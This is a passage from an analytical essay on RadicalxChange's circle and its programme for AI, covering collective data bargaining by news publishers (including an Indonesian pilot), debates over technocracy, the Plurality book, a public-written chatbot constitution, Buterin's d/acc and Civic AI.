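A coalition also needs something buyers can't get elsewhere. Prewitt (2025), in *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy*, conceded that specialised data is unlikely to be critical for the best general models, though it may let its owners build competitive models in their own field. He thought earlier intermediaries had focused too much on protecting existing data, when they should have helped members produce new data. RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* gives a small example. Serpentine Arts Technologies, the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, RxC and several legal partners wrote rules for governing a dataset of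 UK choir recordings, which developers can use to train AI.

By this standard, old news articles are weak bargaining material because AI companies have already copied many of them. Today's news is stronger because it can't be in the training data of a model that finished training last month.

### How the RxC and OpenMined system works

RxC and OpenMined announced a joint project for publishers in spring 2025. RadicalxChange calls it "federated data bargaining" and said at the launch that it was prototyping the system with several media partners, which it didn't name. The two nonprofits' descriptions, including OpenMined's *Why Blocking, Licensing & Pay-to-Access Are Insufficient*, fit together roughly like this:

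1. A publisher installs a plugin for WordPress, a common program for running websites, which connects its articles to the system.
2. The articles stay on a server under the publisher's control, where software makes them searchable.
3. The publisher decides who may use them, for what purpose and at what price, or delegates access to a trade association.
4. An AI company sends a query when it needs an answer, for example about yesterday's flood in a particular town. The server checks who is asking and applies the terms.
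5. The server sends back a paragraph, a whole article or a generated answer, along with the source. It logs the use, and the publisher charges for it.

Under an ordinary licence, the AI company gets a full copy of the archive, and the publisher can't easily check what happens to it. Charging per query is also much easier, because bills can be based on a log of queries rather than on what each article contributed to a model's output. Nobody can yet work out those contributions because, as OpenMined notes, the tools for tracing output back to training data are unreliable for large models.

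OpenMined exaggerates when it says that content "never leaves" the publisher's infrastructure, since a paragraph or article sent in answer to a query does leave. The publisher can limit how much it sends, but it has no technical control over the text afterwards. The system also doesn't stop crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, from reading the same article on the publisher's public site. Publishers can block crawlers, but OpenMined cites a study in which those that did lost 23% of their total traffic and 14% of their human traffic.

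The two nonprofits differ on who should set the price. In *EU Data Union Strategy*, a submission to the European Commission, RadicalxChange asked for representatives who could set prices and licensing terms for a whole sector. In OpenMined's version, each publisher sets its own price, and a collective can only recommend terms. If ten outlets report the same flood, the AI company can query the cheapest, and the other nine have a reason to undercut it, which puts the outlets in the same position as the four siblings.

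Sector-wide prices would solve that, but competitors who agree on a price are normally called a cartel. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that collective action could create unhealthy "labor cartel" conditions. RxC answers that workers in the Industrial Revolution also faced powerful employers and needed unions to match them. This argument is fairly convincing for bargaining with a handful of giant AI companies, but much less so for bargaining with a small developer, who would pay the same cartel price. Vincent and colleagues suggest one way to avoid this problem: sharing data freely with everyone except the market leaders.

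### The Indonesian pilot

The Indonesian Cyber Media Association, or AMSI, has taken the system furthest. In June, Bezushko (2026) reported on its work in *AMSI*, written for the Global Forum for Media Development. A study with Monash University Indonesia followed 44 news outlets from September 2024 to November 2025. Visitor numbers fell at 37 of them, and the median decline was about 45%.

A fall in visitors can have many causes. The study has more direct evidence for large publishers, whose click-through rates showed a statistically significant drop after Google expanded AI Overview, the generated answers above its search results. Publishers also pay to serve the crawlers. Halim (2026), who heads research and development at the Indonesian news company Tempo, reported in *AI crawlers eat the news and publishers pay for it* that Tempo's infrastructure bill rose by about 20% when it did not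 explicitly block AI bots.

AMSI then commissioned a survey of 262 media companies to see whether they could respond. Almost half didn't know how to protect their sites from AI crawlers, and only 3.4% had combined several protective tools. Large companies scored 2.81 on the survey's readiness index and small ones 1.98. More than 70% of AMSI's members are small local outlets outside Jakarta, often without technical or legal staff. Most of these outlets couldn't run such a system or negotiate a contract alone, which is a better argument for a collective than any based on price.

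AMSI began building a shared access point on OpenMined's software with money from the International Fund for Public Interest Media. By June 2026 it was testing the system, including the parts that handle queries, attribution and payment, with 50 publishers. It aimed to open the system to approved AI companies by the third quarter. Halim named Sahabat AI, a local provider, as the first target, and said publishers would take their demands to the global companies later. No AI company is publicly known to have paid through the system by December 2026.

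On its website, RxC describes 500 Indonesian newsrooms bargaining collectively, which overstates what AMSI had reported. That figure is close to AMSI's whole membership, which Halim put at over 500, and ten times the number of newsrooms in the test. RxC helped develop the bargaining model and an early prototype with OpenMined, but its part in the Indonesian pilot is undocumented. Neither Halim nor Bezushko mentions RxC; both name OpenMined as the partner. In July 2025, RxC's staff listed an Indonesian effort called CTRL+J among "similar initiatives" to theirs.

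If payments do come, large outlets may get most of the money. AMSI plans to pay by use, and national titles will probably attract more queries than a small-town site. A local outlet has an advantage only when somebody asks about its town and it is the only source. AMSI could guarantee every member a minimum share, but that would give the biggest members a reason to leave and sell on their own.

Groups that bargain collectively over data would have buyers, at least for a while. News Corp's five-year deal with OpenAI is worth $250 million, according to OpenMined, which argues that such deals undercut smaller publishers holding out for better terms. The Reuters Institute quotes a former Google executive saying that OpenAI seems to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest.

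### Getting AI companies to pay

By October, the big licensing agreements seemed to be slowing down, according to *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026). Some companies now pay when they use an article in an answer, but the buyers set the rate, according to *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026). Collective licences have also begun to find customers. In November, Yahoo became the first licensee of the Internet Licensing Collective, which covers content in AI search, according to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026).

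AI companies have less reason to pay if American courts decide that training on copyrighted work is "fair use", which requires no permission. OpenAI and Microsoft make that argument in the lawsuit that *The New York Times* filed in 2023. According to *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion* (Wright, 2026), the case was still open at the end of October, when the Wikimedia Foundation submitted a brief proposing a compromise. A ruling for the AI companies would hurt publishers who want payment for training on old articles. It would matter less for new articles behind a paywall or on a controlled server, because an AI company would still need the publisher's cooperation to get them.

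Almost the whole Danish news industry negotiates through one organisation, which has interim agreements with Google, Bing and other search engines but no way to compel payment. Its chief executive told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI doesn't dispute having trained on Danish articles but won't pay for them. No Danish publisher has signed its own deal with OpenAI, and the organisation announced a lawsuit against the company in February 2026.

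The following month, on 20 March, the Trump administration released a legislative framework for AI. It recommended that Congress consider letting rights holders negotiate together for payment from AI companies "without incurring antitrust liability", and it left fair use to the courts. In its newsletter *Civic AI Launches at Oxford*, RadicalxChange welcomed this as the approach it had been advocating, but said it "didn't have a direct line" to the provision.

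The recommendation matches the safe harbor that Vincent and colleagues wanted. It is much narrower than the Data Freedom Act because it covers only rights holders, not everyone whose clicks and messages companies collect. It also protects publishers who bargain together but does not oblige AI companies to bargain with them, and the Danish publishers have had trouble getting AI companies to bargain.

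Prewitt has since co-written a proposal that includes such an obligation. In *Toward Associational Data Rights*, Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues (2026) called for "Data Rights Associations" with which technology companies would have to negotiate in good faith, and for a neutral arbitrator to step in when talks fail. The Institute for Family Studies published the brief in August, and one of its four authors is a vice president at OpenMined. The brief comes from people connected to the foundation but is not an RxC publication.

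Indonesia may have given up the power to impose a duty like this on American companies. Its trade agreement with the United States bars it from requiring US digital services to support Indonesian news organisations through paid licences or revenue sharing, according to The Jakarta Post's *Copyright and journalism* (2026). That conflicts with a 2024 Indonesian regulation requiring platforms to compensate publishers. A copyright bill awaiting debate in July would also require payment, and the newspaper thought it would strengthen publishers' legal position. As the newspaper describes it, the trade agreement doesn't prevent voluntary deals, so AMSI can still sell access to willing buyers. The agreement also applies only to American companies, which makes a local provider like Sahabat AI a sensible place for AMSI to start.

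## Plurality as a programme for AI and its influence

The case for data coalitions is part of a wider argument about who should decide what AI does. Weyl began making that argument in 2019, around the time he was turning against parts of his book.

### The argument over technocracy

In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, Weyl (2019) defined technocracy as leaving most policy to experts who use formal methods to optimise social outcomes. The experts pick a measurable target, such as economic growth. The public may judge the final result, or respond through channels the experts provide, such as votes and likes.

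Weyl argued that every formal model leaves something out, and that the people who know what is missing are often outside the profession. If experts listen to them only after seeing the final result, he argued, the damage has already happened. His most severe example is the Soviet famine in Ukraine, when Stalin's circle treated early warnings as the work of enemies. He also criticised broadcast spectrum auctions, which he said were so complicated that experts friendly with the designers could profit from them.

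He wanted designers to balance how well a system performs on its own terms against its "fidelity", meaning how much of the real world it takes into account, and its "legibility", meaning whether outsiders understand it well enough to criticise it. Fidelity and legibility conflict because a more faithful system is usually more complicated.

Weyl then turned to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He compared it to asking how to make a "genius dictator" serve the public. A democrat would refuse to have the dictator at all, and Weyl likewise wanted institutions that stop any small group, or any AI, from holding so much power. His argument is a good reason to worry about who controls AI, but it doesn't replace alignment, because even a thousand modest AI systems would each need to do what their users intend.

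The blogger Scott Alexander replied in 2021 with *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*. He listed expert-led projects that he thought had gone well despite public resistance, including compulsory vaccination and court-ordered school desegregation. He also pointed out that some of the people Weyl criticised didn't fit Weyl's definition of a technocrat, such as Robert Moses, who rebuilt much of New York but had no formal training in planning.

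Alexander thought the word "technocracy" ran together five separate questions:

- whether change comes from above or evolves from below;
- whether a fixed rule or somebody's judgement decides;
- how democratic the government is;
- whether experts or the public have more influence;
- whether anyone consults the people affected.

He was most interested in fixed rules, which he defended as protection against bias. Politicians who draw electoral districts by hand can shape each one to favour their party. If they have to choose a formula for compact districts instead, they can tilt the result only slightly, and anyone can inspect the formula.

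In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl conceded that he had misunderstood some views of the rationalists, the online community around Alexander that his essay had criticised. He said the essay was partly self-criticism, since he was best known for designing mechanisms. He objected to adopting such mechanisms without explaining them in terms that people who think differently could accept. He also rejected Alexander's desegregation example, because decades of activism had come before the court's decision, and offered Taiwan's handling of Covid as a success for more open methods. The Taiwan example is no clearer than Alexander's, since Taiwan also had an expert-led command centre and strict border controls.

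Alexander and Weyl disagreed less than they seemed to. Alexander's formula protects people only if they can inspect it, which is much the same as what Weyl meant by legibility. Some ideas from Weyl's own circle do badly by that standard. A legislator can learn quadratic voting in a few minutes, but a Gitcoin donor would struggle to work out how cluster match applied to her gift.

### The case against autonomous AI

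Alexander declined to discuss the section on AI, which he thought was much worse than the rest. Weyl answered that he was writing a paper on the subject with Divya Siddarth, a researcher who, like him, worked with both RxC and Microsoft. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) criticised the leading AI companies for trying to build systems that compete with people, work autonomously and centralise power.

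Siddarth and colleagues argued that whether improving a machine puts it in competition with workers depends on how capable it already is. Improving it from 20% to 30% of a worker's ability replaces almost nobody, and once it is twice as good as the worker, further improvement replaces nobody new. Most of the job losses come around 100%, which is where companies aim when they treat human performance as the benchmark. Siddarth and colleagues preferred projects like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, because computers were already better than people at that task and the results help medical researchers. This advice is useful for choosing a task but less useful for a general system, which will pass human level at different times in different jobs.

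They also cited an estimate that automation accounts for 50 to 70% of the rise in wage inequality in recent decades. They acknowledged that this automation didn't rely on the tools people now call AI. The estimate therefore shows how much replacing workers can widen wage inequality, but it isn't evidence about today's models.

Siddarth and colleagues objected to autonomy on the grounds that intelligence is mostly social. People solve hard problems by talking to each other and drawing on what earlier generations wrote. They also argued that a system pursuing a fixed target alone will tend to overdo whatever it can measure, as social networks did when they maximised clicks. They wanted limited systems that stay in constant contact with people.

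Centralisation follows from the other two aims. A company that gets credit for what its machine does unaided has reason to put as much money as possible into the machine and involve as few people as possible. Siddarth and colleagues noted that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in one year through OpenAI, which had about 150 employees. They calculated that the Soviet planning agency directed about as much investment per employee in 1975. The comparison is loose, since the planners' decisions were binding on a whole economy, while OpenAI's customers could go elsewhere.

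Their alternative has three principles. "Complementarity" means building technology that works with people instead of replacing them, "participation" means letting people help set its goals, and "mutualism" means supporting many different approaches that build on each other. In practice, they wanted companies to pay for data, give communities a say over models built from that data, and report how each technology affects the distribution of power.

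Siddarth and colleagues also doubted that general AI was a meaningful goal. They argued that different tasks call for very different structures, so there is little support for the idea of intelligence as a single, universal quality. That argument looks much weaker now. By December 2026 the same general-purpose models can complete a day's work for a skilled programmer and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Their abilities are still uneven, and *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) describes a school of thought that sees AI's failures as signs of a different kind of cognition. But a machine can do a person's job without thinking like a person. The point about social intelligence holds up better, because these models learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

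The worry about power doesn't depend on those doubts. It may even be more serious if they are wrong, because a company that controls a very capable system has more power than one that wasted its money. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for business access to language models by late 2025. It adds that similar models share blind spots, so mistakes that separate people used to make at different times could happen everywhere at once. Three competing suppliers are not a central planner, but customers who can switch between them still have no vote on how any of them trains its models.

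### The Plurality book

In 2024 Weyl and Tang expanded the alternative into a book, *Plurality*. They drafted it in public with many online contributors and gave up the copyright. They define Plurality as technology for collaboration across social difference.

Much of the book concerns a trade-off between depth and breadth. Two old friends can tell each other a great deal, whereas a market price combines the choices of millions of people into a single number. Weyl and Tang want technology that makes this trade-off less severe. They discuss brain interfaces and shared virtual spaces for small groups, online deliberation for larger ones, and voting and markets for whole societies. Quadratic voting is one of the tools for whole societies, and it lets a mass ballot record some information about how strongly people feel.

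Taiwan is the book's main example. Tang belonged to g0v, a group of volunteer programmers who built tools for public debate around the Sunflower Movement, the student-led protests of 2014. Tang later joined the government as digital minister. For vTaiwan, an online forum for debating new laws, the volunteers adopted Polis, a program developed in Seattle. Polis asks people to agree or disagree with short statements and lets them add their own. Participants can't reply to each other, so they have little reason to provoke one another. The software groups people by how they voted and highlights statements that every group supports.

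Siddarth and colleagues wrote that more than half of Taiwan's 24 million people had taken part through vTaiwan and Join, another government-linked platform. That figure doesn't measure how often the government changed a decision because of what people said.

### A constitution written by the public

The closest link between these ideas and a leading AI company is the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that Siddarth founded with Saffron Huang. Its connection with RxC is through Siddarth and her earlier work, and the foundation itself wasn't a partner in the experiment. In 2023 the Project and Anthropic tested whether the public could write the principles that guide a chatbot. Anthropic already trained its Claude models with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. The experiment had four steps:

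1. The organisers recruited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative of the country.
2. The participants used Polis to submit 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave, and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The organisers turned statements with support across the opinion groups into a constitution.
4. Anthropic trained one small model on the public constitution and another on its own, then compared them.

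The third step multiplies together the shares of the two groups that support a statement. Suppose one group has 60 people and the other has 40, and two statements each get 60 votes. The first gets 54 votes from the larger group and 6 from the smaller, or 90% and 15% of their members. The second gets 36 and 24, or 60% of each group. The products are about 0.14 and 0.36, so the second statement ranks higher although the vote totals are equal.

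The two constitutions overlapped by about half. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people rated them as equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions the researchers measured.

This is good evidence that a company can use public input without making its model worse, but weaker evidence that the public can settle hard questions about AI, because the method discards statements that divide the groups. Participants disagreed about individual liberty and collective welfare, for instance, and the constitution left such disputes out. Anthropic also kept control over how the results were used. In 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its public models. By 2025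 the Collective Intelligence Project had moved on to repeated surveys about AI in dozens of countries and to a platform where communities write their own tests for models.

Researchers working on pluralistic alignment study related questions, such as whether a model should present several reasonable answers or adapt to the values of a particular group. The shared word "plural" doesn't show that the idea came from RxC, because value pluralism is much older in moral philosophy and machine-learning researchers had their own reason to take it up, since training on averaged preferences can erase minority views. The public constitution is a documented link between RxC's circle and this kind of work, but the wider field is connected to the circle only by similar ideas.

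Weyl, Siddarth and Shrey Jain applied similar ideas to online communication in *Plural Publics* (2023). They proposed keeping information within the group it was meant for, partly through digital signatures that prove who sent a message only to its intended reader. This would make a leaked message easier to deny, though a reader could still repeat what it said.

*Prosocial Media* (2025), which they wrote with Tang and others, proposes that social networks rank posts higher when people from different communities support them. The networks would also show readers which communities agree or disagree about a post. A platform that earns money from outrage would need a reason to switch, so the paper suggests that communities and organisations could pay for the service.

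### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin is connected with RxC through his seat on the board and his papers with Weyl. His own programme for AI, d/acc, began with an essay on his website in 2023. In *d/acc* (2025), he defined it as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without relying on a central authority. His examples include air filters, open-source vaccines, privacy tools and Community Notes, the system that adds crowd-written corrections to posts on X.

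Buterin thinks defence and democracy depend on each other. When attacking is easy, people turn to a strong protector, who may then stay in charge for good. Fast AI progress could also make a small lead permanent. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if all AI systems grow exponentially at the same rate, a system twice as capable as its rival stays twice as capable. But if the growth rate itself rises as systems improve, the leader pulls further ahead.

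The obvious remedy of spreading technology more widely can also spread danger. The Center for Humane Technology's *The Issues* warns that AI concentrates political and economic influence while also putting dangerous capabilities in many more hands. Buterin accepts this, so he criticises people who want to decentralise AI without favouring defence. His approach of favouring defence works well for an air filter, which is hard to turn into a weapon, but less well for an AI system that finds software flaws, since the same search helps both those who fix them and those who exploit them.

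AI safety researchers made a different objection, which Buterin called the most compelling. They argued that if superintelligence may be only a few years away, there isn't time to build all these defences, and governments must also slow the dangerous work. Buterin replied with two proposals, the milder of which is legal liability for harm caused by AI. Liability could fall on users, on the companies that offer or develop the models, and even on the owners of equipment that an AI hacks, which would encourage those owners to secure it.

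If liability isn't enough, Buterin would support cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week. The signatures would apply to every chip at once, so the bodies couldn't single out one country or company. But any one of them could shut down large-scale AI everywhere by refusing to sign. This would create a lot of the central power that the programme is meant to avoid, though Buterin presents it as a last resort.

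In a December 2025 essay on the balance of power, Buterin worried that companies now sell products to everybody while keeping control of how those products work. He suggested policies that force control to spread, such as open technical standards and limits on non-compete agreements. He again saw d/acc as the way to make a world with many powerful groups safe enough to live in.

### Team Mirai in Japan

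Takahiro Anno, a software engineer and science-fiction writer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 and lost. He then founded a party, Team Mirai, which won eleven parliamentary seats in 2026. Anno is known for "broad listening", in which a language model extracts the separate points from thousands of public comments, groups similar ones and summarises each group. A politician can then read a few pages instead of all the comments.

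RxC says the *Plurality* book inspired the party. The claim is plausible, because the book was available before the Tokyo campaign and broad listening resembles Tang's work in Taiwan. But those facts alone don't show how much of Anno's programme came from the book. Winning eleven seats also doesn't show that voters supported broad listening, since a new party can win votes for its candidates, its other policies or its distance from the old parties.

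The method also leaves out an important part of Polis, which has participants vote on each other's statements so that the software can measure agreement. A summary of comments shows what concerned the people who wrote in, but the politician still has to find out what everyone else thinks. A thousand similar comments may come from a thousand people or from one person with a chatbot.

### Civic AI and *The Plural Stack*

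Tang and Caroline Green launched Civic AI at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI in March 2026. They propose AI agents that help people maintain their relationships with each other, called "kamis" after the local spirits of Japanese Shinto. RxC promotes the project, but it is Tang and Green's own. Tang sits on RxC's board, and two other board members, Buterin and Slaughter, spoke at the launch event.

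RadicalxChange calls the framework an "engineering blueprint" and lists six principles. Most of them come from the political theorist Joan Tronto, who describes care as a process that runs from noticing a need to checking whether the help worked. For an agent that schedules a city's home-care visits, they would mean roughly this:

- **Attentiveness:** it looks for people who need visits, including those who haven't asked.
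- **Responsibility:** it makes clear commitments, and a named person or body answers for them.
- **Competence:** it schedules visits reliably, and hands over to staff when it can't.
- **Responsiveness:** it asks patients whether the visits helped and changes the schedule if they didn't.
- **Solidarity:** it works with other agencies on fair terms and lets patients take their records elsewhere.
- **Symbiosis:** it serves this community and this purpose, without trying to expand its role or keep itself running.

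Participants in the launch's Polis exercise broadly agreed on most statements but split into three camps on the rest. One camp trusted technology and opposed mandates, another wanted to use AI now with strong social protections, and the third wanted to slow down until institutions were ready. A city choosing the home-care agent would face the same split, and the six principles don't specify which camp it should follow.

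*The Plural Stack* (Fauler, von Rosenstiel and colleagues, 2026) applies Plurality to Europe's dependence on American technology companies. It was published under the name of the Plurality Community, with a contact address at RxC. It argues that a European technology giant would behave just like an American one, and that governments should fund and buy open protocols, which any provider can use, as they can with email. But an open protocol does not by itself prevent concentration, since a few large companies handle much of the world's email.

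### Can engineers use it?

Critics say the programme is too vague to guide engineering. In his 2022 essay on pluralism, Weyl admitted that his position was "a bit vague". One test is whether two engineers who accept a principle would agree on whether a product follows it.

The rule about support across groups passes this test. Polis expresses that support as a number, Anthropic used the rule to choose principles, and a social network could use it to rank posts. Engineers still have to decide how to sort people into groups, and their choice can change the ranking, but they can state it openly and test the effect of changing it.

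Complementarity does much worse. In 2021 Siddarth and colleagues counted Copilot, an assistant that suggests code to programmers, among the approaches that challenged the ideal of autonomy. Coding assistants have since become agents that finish whole tasks. A company with ten programmers might give them such an agent so that they can build more, or use it to replace five of them. The software is the same in both cases, so telling its engineers to complement people doesn't tell them what to build. At Oxford, Buterin said AI should be a bicycle for the mind and not a self-driving car that people sleep in. This advice has the same problem, because the customer decides how much of the work people still do.

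Some of Civic AI's principles are easier to test than others. Engineers can test a scheduling agent's responsiveness by recording patients' complaints and checking whether its next schedule deals with them. Before they can test symbiosis, somebody in the city must decide what the agent is for, who may change its purpose and when it should shut down.
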